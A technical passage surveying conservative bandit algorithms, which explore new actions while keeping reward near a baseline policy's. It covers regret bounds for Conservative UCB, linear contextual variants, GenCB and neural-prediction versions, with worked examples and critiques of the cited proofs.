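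If μ(a) is above (1 − α)μ₀, the action adds to the budget, and the learner counts it against the budget only because μ(a) is uncertain. The first part of S(a) is then negative and its magnitude grows in proportion to n(a), while the uncertainty grows with √n(a). Their sum has a maximum of L/[μ(a) − (1 − α)μ₀], or equivalently L/[Δ₀ + αμ₀ − Δ(a)]. The limit on the number of plays gives a second bound of about 4L/Δ(a), and the smaller of the two applies.

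In both cases S(a) is at most 8L/max{Δ(a), Δ₀ − Δ(a)} + 2. Summing S(a) over the arms and dividing by αμ₀ gives a bound on N₀, and multiplying that by Δ₀ bounds the regret from those rounds. There are no conservative rounds after τ, so the bound depends on T only through L.

This derivation gives a constant of 8 where the theorem has 6. Wu and colleagues allow for one radius between μ(a) and λ(a), but their definitions require two. The correction doesn't affect the order of the bound.

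The ratio in the last term of the theorem determines how much each alternative adds to that term. A very poor action has a large Δ(a), so the learner discards it quickly. An action much better than the baseline soon earns enough reward to make up for the risk of trying it. The ratio is largest for actions whose means lie halfway between the baseline and the best action, where Δ(a) = Δ₀/2 and the ratio is 2. The K ratios therefore add up to at most 2K, which gives the KL/(αμ₀) term in the worst-case form.

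### How large the penalty is

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two worst-case bounds in the running example are

- BudgetFirst: 200 × 20 = 4,000
- Conservative UCB: 200 + 4 × 20 = 280

The difference widens as the run gets longer. With a million rounds, the figures are 40,000 and 2,080.

These numbers compare how the bounds grow and do not predict actual losses. The figure for BudgetFirst counts every baseline round as a loss of 1, but when μ₀ = 0.5 the gap between the baseline and the best action can't exceed 0.5. If the best action earns 0.6, the total loss over the 4,000 baseline rounds is only 400.

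The logarithms also matter at this horizon. With δ = 1/T, the factor ln(ln T/δ) is 11.4, which raises BudgetFirst's reserve from 4,000 rounds to about 13,500 even if the hidden constant is 1. BudgetFirst would therefore play only the baseline for all 10,000 rounds. For Conservative UCB, L is 76 and KL/(αμ₀) is about 6,100. Always playing the baseline would lose at most 5,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

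A direct calculation shows more clearly how Conservative UCB behaves. Suppose Zonlex has one alternative, a new page with a mean of 0.6, and the observed averages equal the true mean. With δ = 1/10,000, the run goes as follows.

| Plays of the new page | Lower bound on its mean | Baseline rounds so far | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 133 | 0 | 1,197 | 1,330 |
| 300 | 0.18 | about 1,620 | about 1,920 |
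| 800 | 0.33 | about 1,930 | about 2,730 |

For the first 1,330 rounds, the lower bound stays at 0, and the learner has to play nine baseline rounds for each trial of the new page. Then the lower bound begins to rise, and each trial requires fewer baseline rounds. After about 800 trials, the learner never needs the baseline again. The 1,930 baseline rounds add 193 to the regret, all of it due to the constraint, since ordinary UCB would have shown the new page from the start.

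Almost all of this caution is unnecessary in hindsight. Every showing of the new page adds 0.15 to the true budget, so a learner with access to the true budget would need only the first nine baseline rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* shows the same effect in a simulation that includes a version of Conservative UCB that can compute the true budget. That version has almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, so most of ordinary Conservative UCB's extra regret in that test comes from loose lower bounds rather than the constraint itself.

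Narrower intervals therefore help a good deal. Wu and colleagues also offer a more complicated ψ that grows with ln ln n instead of ln n, which in this example cuts the number of baseline rounds from about 1,930 to about 535.

### Small α and a nearly optimal baseline

The penalty grows as α shrinks. With α = 0.01, K/(αμ₀) is 800, four times the 200 for UCB itself. At α = 1/T, the shortfall allowed over the whole run is only μ₀. For T = 10,000, the learner could not make its first trial until the last round, so learning is impossible. If α is T^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, the worst-case penalty is of order T^a, up to logarithmic factors.

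Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty can stay small even for a tiny α if the baseline is close to optimal and most of the other actions are clearly worse, because the learner then discards the poor actions quickly and loses little reward in the baseline rounds. Their bound supports this for the poor actions but not for the best one. The best action has a gap of 0, so its ratio in the last term is Δ₀/Δ₀ = 1 however good the baseline is, and a penalty of 6L/(αμ₀) remains.

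The proof can do better if it keeps the αμ₀ that the theorem drops. The amount charged to the best action is at most L/(Δ₀ + αμ₀), which adds regret of at most LΔ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)]. This does go to zero as the baseline approaches the optimum. Yang and colleagues prove a penalty of this form for all K alternatives together, for an algorithm that uses the same kind of test. Apart from logarithms, it is

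KΔ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)].

In the running example this is 73 for a gap of 0.5, 53 for a gap of 0.1 and 13 for a gap of 0.01, compared with 80 in the worst-case bound of Wu and colleagues. The reduction becomes large only when Δ₀ is smaller than αμ₀, which means the baseline is already within its owner's tolerance.

### A constraint in expectation

If an owner cares only about average performance over many runs, the learner can use Conservative UCB with δ = 1/T and the slightly stricter share α′ described earlier. These settings guarantee the constraint in expectation.

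The change has little effect on regret. The intervals fail with probability at most 1/T, and the regret in a failed run is at most T, so failures add at most 1 to the expected regret. L is now of order ln(KT). For T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, α′ is 0.0999, and the stricter share raises the penalty by less than 0.1%. However, the learner needs to know T in advance to set δ, which the high-probability version doesn't require.

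### An unknown baseline mean

If μ₀ is unknown, the learner has to estimate it as it does the other arms' means. An estimate that is too low makes the constraint seem easier to satisfy than it is, while one that is too high makes the learner overestimate the reward it has earned from playing the baseline.

Wu and colleagues handle both risks by combining the two places where μ₀ enters the budget. The baseline has earned N₀μ₀ and the constraint demands (1 − α)μ₀t, so together they contribute

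(N₀ − (1 − α)t)·μ₀.

When the learner has played the baseline in less than a fraction 1 − α of the rounds, the bracket is negative, and replacing μ₀ with its upper confidence bound is the cautious choice. When it has played the baseline in at least that fraction, the baseline rounds alone satisfy the constraint, whatever μ₀ is and whatever the other rounds earned, so using the upper bound is safe there too. With α = 0.1, for example, the learner can try another arm in round 10 after nine baseline rounds, even though it knows very little about μ₀.

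Theorem 5 shows that this version satisfies the constraint with the same probability and has regret of the same order. The constant 6 in the last term becomes 7, and the first sum now includes the baseline, which adds 4L/Δ₀ + Δ₀. This term is added because the baseline's upper bound can now be the highest, so UCB sometimes also plays the baseline to learn more about it.

The proof again uses the last baseline round. If the learner has played the baseline only about L/Δ₀² times, those rounds add at most about L/Δ₀ to the regret. If it has played the baseline more often, the upper bound on the baseline's mean is within Δ₀/2 of μ₀, and the earlier argument works with a slightly higher reward requirement. The constants depend on the same single-radius step as before, so they too should be somewhat larger.

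### Alternatives to falling back on the baseline

When UCB's choice is too risky, Wu and colleagues suggest playing the action with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline, which may not be the best safe action. The baseline's lower bound is μ₀, so this action is either the baseline or one that almost certainly earns at least as much. Playing it builds the budget at least as fast as playing the baseline and adds no more regret.

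This variant is preferable in practice, but it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. UCB tries the alternatives about equally often until they prove inferior. By the time one alternative has a lower bound above μ₀, the learner also has a fair amount of data on the others. It will soon either rule them out or find them safe, and in both cases the conservative rounds end.

With a single alternative, the variant makes no difference, because the budget test already allows the learner to play that action once its lower bound reaches μ₀. In the example with the new page, the lower bound takes about 7,200 plays to reach μ₀, while the conservative rounds end after 800. The variant helps only if one action's lower bound has already reached μ₀ while UCB selects another action to explore.

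A referee asked Wu and colleagues why the algorithm doesn't choose the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass the budget test. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* later adopted this rule. Suppose that UCB's first choice fails the test and two other actions pass it. The first has an average of 0.55 and a very narrow interval, and the second has a wide interval that reaches 0.8. Choosing the highest lower bound favours the first action, which builds the budget but gives the learner little new information. Choosing the highest upper bound favours the second, which might turn out to be the best action. The learner can then explore in a round when Conservative UCB would have played the baseline.

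### Constraints on the rewards actually received

The same referee raised a more basic objection. Zonlex pays its bills from actual revenue, so a constraint meant to protect its cash should apply to that revenue and not to mean rewards. Conservative UCB can satisfy its constraint while a run of bad luck leaves the company short of cash.

Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, study this form of the constraint. Their method, GenCB, can use any standard bandit algorithm to choose among the alternatives. Before each round, it checks whether the total reward so far would still be at least (1 − α)μ₀t if the next trial yielded no reward. If so, it lets the bandit algorithm choose. Otherwise, it plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues use the same test in their version for adversarial rewards, which has a larger penalty.

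GenCB's safety test uses no confidence bound, so the constraint holds with certainty and there is no failure probability δ to choose. GenCB also tends to be less cautious, because it counts the full reward received from each trial. In the example with the new page, if every showing gave a reward of exactly 0.6, GenCB would need only nine baseline rounds in the whole run. Actual rewards are either 0 or 1, so the number varies. If the first visitor to the new page doesn't click, the learner has to play the baseline nine more times before it can try the new page again.

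The regret proof once more considers the last baseline round. After s trials, luck can reduce the total by an amount of order √s, apart from logarithms. A bandit algorithm that has learned to pick good actions earns a surplus of about (Δ₀ + αμ₀)s, which eventually outgrows both the effect of luck and the algorithm's own regret. The expected number of baseline rounds is therefore bounded by a constant that does not depend on T. With UCB as the bandit algorithm, the added regret is of order

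HΔ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)],

multiplied by a squared logarithm of the problem's parameters, where H is the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the suboptimal alternatives.

By comparison, the penalty in Theorem 2 grows with ln T. The bound from Du and colleagues, which they present as an improvement, avoids this growth but is better only for extremely long runs, because ln T is small at any realistic horizon and their constants are large. The lemma behind their bound multiplies H by more than 2,000 before applying the squared logarithm. GenCB's more practical advantage is that it can count the reward it has earned without first proving that an action is good.

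The certainty depends on the baseline giving a reward of exactly μ₀ each time. Du and colleagues note that a small change to the test allows the baseline's reward to vary within a known range, as long as the lower end is above zero. A single visitor's response doesn't meet that condition, since the reward is 0 if the visitor doesn't click, but a page's revenue over a whole day might.

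## Keeping a fraction of the baseline's reward when actions depend on context

Conservative UCB learns about each action separately and compares all of them with a single baseline action. This is impractical for a website that picks a page for each visitor, because the site may have thousands of pages and the best one depends on the visitor. The baseline here is the site's existing policy, which also shows different pages to different people, so its expected reward changes from round to round.

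In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information about the round, called the context, before it chooses. The linear version gives every available action a known feature vector φ, a list of d numbers that describes the action and the context together. The action's expected reward is the inner product

θ*·φ = θ*₁φ₁ + … + θ*_dφ_d,

where θ* is an unknown vector that stays the same in every round. For example, one feature might be 1 when a news site offers a sports story to a reader who follows sport, and 0 otherwise. The matching entry of θ* is then the amount that this adds to the chance of a click. A click on one story therefore gives the learner information about every story with similar features, including stories it has never shown. The set of actions can change in each round and can even be infinite.

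*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* applies the fraction constraint to this model, where b(t) is now the expected reward of the baseline policy's action in round t. The paper measures regret against the best action for each round's context. The analysis assumes that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, that θ* has length at most B, that every feature vector has length at most D, and that the noise is σ-subgaussian.

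The basic version also assumes that the learner knows b(t). A company can learn from its records how well its policy performs without learning θ*, because those records cover only the kinds of action that the policy chooses.

### How CLUCB works

Conservative linear UCB (CLUCB) works like Conservative UCB. The main difference is that CLUCB keeps one confidence region for θ* instead of a separate interval for each action.

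After s optimistic plays (rounds in which it did not fall back on the baseline), the learner computes θ̂, a least-squares estimate of θ*, and the matrix

V = λI + (the sum of φφᵀ over those plays),

where λ is a positive constant that keeps the estimate stable when there is little data. The confidence region is an ellipsoid around θ̂, made up of every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², with β = σ√(d·ln[(1 + (s + 1)D²/λ)/δ]) + B√λ.

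With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round. It is narrower in directions the learner has tried more often. For any vector u, u·θ ranges from u·θ̂ − βw(u) to u·θ̂ + βw(u) within the ellipsoid, where w(u) = √(uᵀV⁻¹u) measures the uncertainty in the direction of u.

In each round, CLUCB takes the following steps:

1. It computes the upper end φ·θ̂ + βw(φ) for every available action and proposes the action with the highest one.
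2. It adds up the feature vectors of all past optimistic plays and of the proposed action. Call the sum u.
3. It computes L = u·θ̂ − βw(u), the lowest total reward that these plays could have under any θ in the ellipsoid.
4. It adds to L the baseline's known rewards from past conservative rounds. If the result is at least (1 − α)[b(1) + … + b(t)], it plays the proposed action and updates the ellipsoid. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

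If θ* is in the ellipsoid, L can't exceed the true total, so the constraint holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A safety test in two dimensions

Suppose Zonlex describes each page by two numbers, the share of its space given to products and the share given to articles. A page with only products has features (1, 0), and a page with only articles has (0, 1). The old page has features (0.5, 0.5), is the same for every visitor, and earns a known reward of 0.5 per round. Let α = 0.1, δ = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and λ = B = D = 1.

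So far the learner has shown the products page 99 times, the articles page 24 times and the old page 400 times. V is therefore diagonal with entries 1 + 99 = 100 and 1 + 24 = 25, and β is 3.17. Let the estimate be θ̂ = (0.6, 0.4). The upper ends are

- products page: 0.6 + 3.17/10 = 0.92
- articles page: 0.4 + 3.17/5 = 1.03

The learner proposes the articles page, which has the lower estimate but the greater uncertainty.

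The safety test covers 99 plays of the products page and 25 of the articles page, so u = (99, 25). The estimated total is 99 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.4 = 69.4. The uncertainty w(u) is √(99²/100 + 25²/25) = 11.09, which gives

L = 69.4 − 3.17 × 11.09 = 34.2.

The old page has earned 200 in its 400 rounds, which brings the cautious total to 234.2. At round 524, the constraint requires 0.45 × 524 = 235.8. The proposal falls short by 1.6, so the learner shows the old page. Each conservative round narrows the gap by 0.05, so the articles page would pass after 32 more.

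The parameter that produces L is about (0.32, 0.11), which is unfavourable to both pages. The ellipsoid allows a mean as low as 0.28 for the products page and a negative mean for the articles page, but no single point in it gives both. If the learner bounded each page separately, as Conservative UCB does, and replaced the negative bound with zero, its lower bound on the total would be 28.0 instead of 34.2. The learner would then need more than 120 extra conservative rounds.

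CLUCB still leaves out some useful information. The old page earns exactly 0.5 with features (0.5, 0.5), so the two entries of θ* must add up to 1. If the learner kept only the points of the ellipsoid that satisfy this equation, L would be 48.4, and the articles page would pass after 148 conservative rounds instead of 432. Kazerouni and colleagues leave baseline data out of the ellipsoid mainly to keep the analysis simple, and they note that the algorithm could use it.

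### Bounding the conservative rounds

In its optimistic rounds, CLUCB plays the action that linear UCB would choose from the same data. Its regret therefore splits into two parts:

R(T) ≤ (regret of linear UCB in the optimistic rounds) + N·Δ_max.

Here N is the number of conservative rounds, and Δ_max is the largest gap between the best action and the baseline in any round. Linear UCB's regret is at most of order d√T·ln(DT/(λδ)), so the remaining step is to bound N.

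As with Conservative UCB, the proof looks at the last conservative round, τ. Let N₀ be the number of conservative rounds before τ, and let s be the number of earlier optimistic plays plus the proposal that the learner rejected in round τ. Then τ = N₀ + s. Because the test failed,

α[b(1) + … + b(τ)] < (sum of b(t) over the s rounds) − L.

The right side is the learner's most pessimistic estimate of how far it has fallen behind the baseline in those s rounds. The left side is at least αb_min(N₀ + s), where b_min is the smallest reward the baseline earns in any round.

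Let Δ_min be the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline. In each of the s rounds, the upper end for the proposed action is at least the best action's mean, so it is at least b(t) + Δ_min. That upper end exceeds the proposed action's true mean by at most 2βw(φ). The true total over the s rounds in turn exceeds L by at most 2β times the sum of the w(φ). The right side is therefore at most

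4β·(sum of w(φ) over the s rounds) − sΔ_min.

The sum of w(φ) grows slowly because each play in a direction reduces the uncertainty there. A standard lemma bounds the sum of the squares w(φ)², each capped at 1, by 2d·ln(1 + sD²/(λd)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the capped w(φ) is then at most of order √(ds), up to a logarithm. The capped sum is enough, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit the shortfall in any one round. Since β is itself of order √d, the result is

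αb_min·N₀ ≤ 8dc·√s·ln(2sD²/(λδ)) − (Δ_min + αb_min)·s,

where c = σ + B√λ. The positive term grows roughly as √s and the negative one in proportion to s, so the right side has a maximum that does not depend on T. Kazerouni and colleagues show that it is at most 114d²c²ℓ²/(Δ_min + αb_min), with

ℓ = ln(64dcD/[√(λδ)·(Δ_min + αb_min)]).

Dividing by αb_min and adding round τ itself gives

N ≤ 1 + 114d²c²ℓ²/[αb_min(Δ_min + αb_min)].

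The preprint states this bound inconsistently. Its Theorem 5 leaves out the division by αb_min, although the last line of the proof requires it. Its Theorem 6, which gives the total regret, divides by Δ_min + αb_min twice. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites the published conference version and quotes Theorem 5 with the denominator derived here.

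With the constants from the Zonlex example and Δ_min = 0, Theorem 5 as printed limits the number of conservative rounds to 2.3 million, but the correct limit is 46 million. The expression in Theorem 6 comes to 914 million. None of these figures is useful for a run of 10,000 rounds.

The added regret is at most N·Δ_max, which is of order

d²Δ_max/[αb_min(Δ_min + αb_min)],

apart from ℓ² and c². The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for separate actions has the same form, with K in place of d². A site with 1,000 pages and five features would therefore have a factor of 25 instead of 1,000. The saving depends on the rewards really being linear in the features. If they aren't, the ellipsoid may exclude every parameter that fits the true rewards, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

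A baseline policy that adapts to its visitors probably makes the best choice for at least some of them. Δ_min is then zero, and the bound grows as 1/(αb_min)², so halving α quadruples it. The bound also becomes very large if the baseline earns almost nothing from one kind of visitor. But the proof uses b_min only as a floor for the baseline's total reward, so a few such visitors would do much less harm than the formula implies.

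### When the baseline's reward is unknown

If b(t) is unknown, the learner has to estimate the baseline's rewards from the same data as everything else. Kazerouni and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, CLUCB2. (*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* uses the same name for a different algorithm.)

Each conservative round still adds αb(t) to the budget. CLUCB2 of Kazerouni and colleagues counts the current round as optimistic and plays the proposed action if

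(lowest total of the optimistic plays) + α·(lowest total of the past conservative plays) ≥ (1 − α)·(highest total that the baseline would have earned in the optimistic rounds).

It finds each of the three totals separately, using the worst θ for each. For the second total, it uses b_min times the number of conservative rounds if that is larger, so it needs b_min as an input.

Unlike CLUCB, this algorithm also learns from its conservative rounds. Its confidence region is the intersection of all the ellipsoids so far, as the proof requires. This can make the lowest and highest totals harder to compute, because over an intersection they have no simple formula like u·θ̂ − βw(u). In practice, the ellipsoids become nested once there is enough data.

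The number of conservative rounds is at most of order d²c²/(αb_min)², ignoring squared logarithmic factors. This matches CLUCB's bound when Δ_min = 0, but CLUCB's bound is smaller when the baseline is always clearly worse than the best action. For example, with αb_min = 0.05 and Δ_min = 0.1, CLUCB's factor 1/[αb_min(Δ_min + αb_min)] is about 133, while the factor 1/(αb_min)² in this bound is 400.

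### Bounding the difference directly

The test in CLUCB2 of Kazerouni and colleagues is more cautious than it needs to be because it uses one θ that makes the learner's actions look poor and another that makes the baseline look good, when only one θ can be true. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two identical actions. Suppose the baseline's mean is between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner proposes an action with the same features, and α = 0.1. Bounding the two means separately gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the proposal appears to use up budget. It actually adds a tenth of the baseline's mean, which is at least 0.04. For identical actions, separate bounds understate the guaranteed gain by (1 − α) times the width of the interval.

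Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, bounds the difference directly. For a proposed action with features φ(a) and a baseline action with features φ(b), it computes

z = φ(a) − (1 − α)φ(b),

so that z·θ* is the exact change in the budget. The lowest value of z·θ in the ellipsoid is z·θ̂ − βw(z). Separate bounds would give z·θ̂ − β[w(φ(a)) + (1 − α)w(φ(b))], which is never higher, by the triangle inequality.

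The effect can be large when the two actions are similar. Suppose the ellipsoid is the same as in the Zonlex example, but the old page's mean is unknown. A new page gives 60% of its space to products and 40% to articles, so z = (0.6, 0.4) − 0.9 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.15, −0.05).

| Method | Estimated change in budget | Margin for uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 0.07 | 0.64 | −0.57 |
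| One bound on the difference | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With one bound on the difference, the learner can show the new page even if its budget is zero, whereas with separate bounds it would first have to accumulate 0.57. The old page's lower bound is 0.145, so each conservative round adds a guaranteed 0.0145, and the learner would need 39 such rounds.

In the simpler setting, Wu and colleagues avoided part of this double counting by collecting the terms that contain μ₀, which works when the baseline is one action with one mean. Kazerouni and colleagues' CLUCB2 does something similar for its conservative rounds, but still bounds the learner and the baseline separately in its optimistic rounds.

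Cheng describes two ways to track the budget. The simpler one adds each round's lower bound to a running balance and never revises it. If the learner's first trial of an action had a lower bound of −0.5, that −0.5 stays in the balance for the rest of the run, even if later data prove that the action is better than the baseline. The other method, called refresh, adds up the z vectors of all rounds and uses the current ellipsoid to compute a new lower bound on the whole sum. It then keeps whichever balance is higher, because a new ellipsoid can extend outside the old one and make the recomputed bound worse.

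Kazerouni and colleagues' CLUCB and CLUCB2 already re-evaluate past plays in this way, so refresh restores a feature that the simpler method lacks. In a simulation by Cheng with varied historical data, bounding the difference cut the share of rounds that used the baseline from 88% to 19%, and adding refresh cut it to 0.5%.

Reserve-C4B also accepts a starting reserve R₀, which permits a fixed shortfall on top of the fraction α, similar to the fixed allowance in the total-shortfall constraint. With R₀ = 5, for example, the learner can fall up to 5 below the usual requirement at any time.

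The algorithm is safe if the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round, because each recorded balance is then at most the true one, and the algorithm never lets the recorded balance fall below zero. The baseline is always available because its mean is known to be nonnegative. Cheng proves no regret bound. At any given moment, bounding the difference permits every action that separate bounds permit, but this does not prove that the total reward will be higher, because the two methods then choose different actions and collect different data.

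### Replacing the ellipsoid with a prediction method

Many rewards are not linear in any convenient set of features. A neural network may predict them well, but its parameters have no simple confidence region such as an ellipsoid. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) considered adding a safety test to Neural UCB, an existing algorithm that builds approximate confidence bounds for neural networks. They rejected this approach because Neural UCB's regret bound grows in proportion to T in the worst case.

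Their algorithms instead use an online regression method, which predicts the result of each action and updates after seeing the result of the action taken. The analysis needs nothing from this method except a bound on its own regret, Reg(T), which is its total prediction loss minus that of the best function in some class. The analysis also assumes that the true function belongs to that class. This assumption is much weaker than linearity, but safety still depends on it.

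Deb and colleagues use costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and require that the learner's total cost never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's. This constraint differs from keeping a fraction of the baseline's reward. Suppose the old page gets a click from 90% of visitors and α = 0.1. The reward constraint lets the learner lose 0.09 clicks per visitor. If the cost is a missed click, the baseline's cost is 0.1 per visitor, and the learner may add only 0.01. A better baseline therefore leaves less room to explore under the cost constraint but more under the reward constraint.

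C-SquareCB, the first of the two algorithms, explores by inverse-gap weighting. Let ŷ(a) be the predicted cost of action a, and let z be the action with the lowest prediction. Each other action has probability

p(a) = 1/(K + γ[ŷ(a) − ŷ(z)]),

and z has the remaining probability. Here K counts all the actions, including the baseline's choice. An action that looks much worse than z gets little probability but is never excluded. The parameter γ increases with the number of exploratory plays, so the learner explores less over time.

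After drawing an action, the learner adds up its predicted cost, the average predicted costs of past exploratory rounds, the known baseline costs of past conservative rounds, and a safety margin. It plays the action if the total is at most (1 + α) times the baseline's cost so far. For n past exploratory rounds, the margin is

16√(n·[Reg(n) + ln(4/δ)]).

The margin replaces the ellipsoid. Reg(n) bounds the sum of the squared prediction errors, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total error is at most of order √n. Adding up the costs actually received would be simpler, and Du and colleagues test received rewards in their linear version of GenCB. Deb and colleagues decided against using received costs because their proof could not then bound the number of conservative rounds.

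The constant 16 makes the test extremely cautious. With δ = 0.01 and Reg(n) = 1, the smallest value the analysis allows, the margin is 42 after one exploratory play. If the baseline costs 0.5 per round, α = 0.1 and the new actions have similar predicted costs, the learner waits until about round 850 for its second trial. But before the first trial, n = 0 and the margin is zero, so the test relies entirely on a prediction made without data, and a poor prediction could break the constraint in round 1. Using n + 1 in the formula would fix this.

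Let y_min be the baseline's smallest cost in any round. With high probability, the regret of C-SquareCB is at most of order

√(KT·Reg(T)) + K·Reg(T)/[αy_min(Δ_min + αy_min)],

leaving out terms in ln(1/δ). The proof again considers the last conservative round, which is why γ has to change over time. If γ were fixed at the best value for the whole horizon, the bound on exploration losses would be of order √T even after a few trials. The number of conservative rounds could then grow with √T too. With the changing γ, the losses after n trials are of order √n, and the denominator comes out the same as for CLUCB.

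For a suitably wide neural network trained by gradient descent, Reg(T) is of order log T, so the term for the conservative rounds also grows with log T. The paper's abstract gives this term as K/α, which is correct if the baseline is worse than the best action by at least a fixed amount in every round. If Δ_min = 0, the term is of order K/α².

The second algorithm, C-FastCB, is designed for problems in which the best policy has a very low cost. It measures prediction errors with a logarithmic loss and changes the probabilities to

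p(a) = ŷ(z)/(Kŷ(z) + γ[ŷ(a) − ŷ(z)]).

The learner explores much less when the lowest predicted cost is close to zero. The table compares the two rules for four actions with γ = 50.

| Predicted cost | Probability under C-SquareCB | Probability under C-FastCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.12 | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.22 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.52 | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The main term of its expected regret is of order √(K·L*·log L*·Reg(T)), where L* is the total cost of the best policy and Reg(T) now refers to the logarithmic loss. If the best policy costs 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds, L* is 100, so √L* is 10 while √T is 100. The term for conservative rounds has the same form as before, with an extra logarithm, so a low L* does not reduce the regret from satisfying the constraint. The theorem's schedule for γ depends on L*, which a learner would not know in advance. In their experiments,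 Deb and colleagues tune a fixed γ instead.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* later used inverse-gap weighting under a constraint that counts only the better item of each pair, so a learner can safely test any item by showing it next to the baseline's choice.

### Unobserved contexts and sets of actions

Sometimes the learner must choose an action before seeing the context. Lin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who selects a crop variety using a weather forecast. The forecast gives the probability of each kind of weather but not which one will occur. The learner averages each action's feature vector over these probabilities and runs CLUCB with the averages.

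Lin and colleagues first bound the regret from random variation in the weather by 4√(2n·ln(1/δ)) after n optimistic plays. Their main theorem replaces this with a constant that doesn't depend on T, but the proof relies on a false lemma, which puts a positive lower bound on an expression that is always negative. Without the lemma, the regret from not seeing the context can still grow as √T. This doesn't change the order of the total regret, since linear UCB's regret already grows that fast.

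The safety guarantee has a similar weakness, because Lin and colleagues define the constraint using the weather that occurs, but the algorithm checks it using averages over the forecast. A run of bad weather for the chosen crops could therefore put the learner below the required reward even when the ellipsoid contains θ*.

In other problems, the learner chooses several actions at once, as a company might when it assigns a group of employees to tasks and sees how well each assignment works out. In *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits*, Zhang, Li and Liu (2019) let the learner pick up to k items per round and observe each item's result. The total reward need not be the sum of these results, but it must not fall when an item improves, and it must change by only a limited amount when the items change slightly. The learner can therefore get a lower bound on the whole set's reward by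 putting each item's lower bound into the reward function.

The baseline in this version is a set with a fixed expected reward. If that reward is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use its upper bound throughout the safety test, as Wu and colleagues did for a single action. The constraint adds regret of order d², multiplied by a logarithm of Tk/d when that is greater than 1.

The formula u·θ̂ − βw(u) gives CLUCB's answer directly, without the search over an infinite set of parameters that Zhang and colleagues cite when they describe their own algorithm as faster. They also prove a tighter regret bound than CLUCB's, of order d√T + d^(3/2) when k = 1, for problems with at least as many features as rounds. This bound guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because regret then can't exceed T, and d√T is larger than T in these problems.

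## Staying close to the baseline in every single round

The per-round constraint requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in that round. Reward gained in earlier rounds can't offset losses from later trials, because each round may affect a different person.

Clinical trials are the most prominent example, but the constraint also suits services with many users. Takemura (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits*, points out that someone who gets a page of poor recommendations may never use the service again. It is also unfair to explore by giving one user bad recommendations while another gets good ones. Khezeli and Bitar, in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, add a practical reason. They quote a 2015 review by Villar, Bowden and Wason, which found that nobody had yet used a bandit algorithm in an actual clinical trial, although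 the model seems well suited to trials. A guarantee for each patient might make such algorithms acceptable.

### A safe step away from the baseline

In a linear problem, a small change to an action's features changes its reward only slightly. The learner can therefore explore by playing actions very close to the baseline. Let x be the baseline action's feature vector and b its known reward, and suppose that the unknown parameter θ* has length at most S. The learner draws a random direction z of length 1 and plays

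(1 − ρ)x + ρz,

where ρ is the size of the step. The expected reward is (1 − ρ)b + ρ(z·θ*). In the worst case, θ* has length S and z points in exactly the opposite direction, so the reward is (1 − ρ)b − ρS. The constraint requires this to be at least (1 − α)b, which rearranges to ρ(S + b) ≤ αb. The largest safe step is therefore

ρ = αb/(S + b).

The formula needs no data, so the learner can use it from the first round. If the baseline's reward varies between b_min and b_max, Moradipari and colleagues use the step αb_min/(S + b_max) in every round. This is smaller than necessary. Since b/(S + b) increases with b, the larger step αb_min/(S + b_min) is also safe in every round.

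One of their simulations has x = (0.6, 0.5), θ* = (0.5, 0.4), S = 1 and α = 0.2. The baseline earns 0.5, so the floor is 0.4 and the largest safe step is 0.1/1.5 = 0.067. The learner plays (0.56, 0.467) plus a vector of length 0.067 in a random direction, which earns 0.467 on average. Since θ* has length 0.64, the reward in the worst direction is 0.424. If θ* had length 1 and the baseline still earned 0.5, that reward would equal the floor of 0.4.

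Khezeli and Bitar derive a similar limit for actions that fill an ellipsoid. Moving a fraction ρ of the way from one action to another changes the reward by at most ρDS, where D is the ellipsoid's longest diameter. The step is safe if that change is no more than the difference between the baseline's reward and the floor. In their simulation, the actions form a disk of diameter 2, S is 1, the baseline earns 2.24 and the floor is 1.792, so ρ can be up to 0.448/2 = 0.224. They call this 0.448 difference an "exploration budget", but the learner gets the same amount in every round and cannot carry any over.

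Small steps yield little information. In the example with a step of 0.067, the learner needs about 450 rounds to learn as much about the direction perpendicular to the baseline as it would from one action of length 1 in that direction. The number of rounds grows as 1/ρ², so halving α quadruples it.

### Why the method fails for unrelated actions

The safe step requires a continuous range of actions between the baseline and the alternatives. It can be used to divide space on a web page, where 7% can go to something new, but not to choose between two surgical operations.

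With a few unrelated actions of unknown value, the learner can hardly explore. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, α = 0.1, and a single alternative earns either 0.4 or 1. If it earns 0.4, even one trial violates the constraint, so a learner that must satisfy the constraint with probability 0.99 may try it with probability at most 0.01 over the whole run. Before the first trial, the learner sees only the baseline's rewards, which are the same in both cases, so the same limit applies when the alternative earns 1. In that case, the learner's expected regret is at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 per round, or 4,950 over 10,000 rounds.

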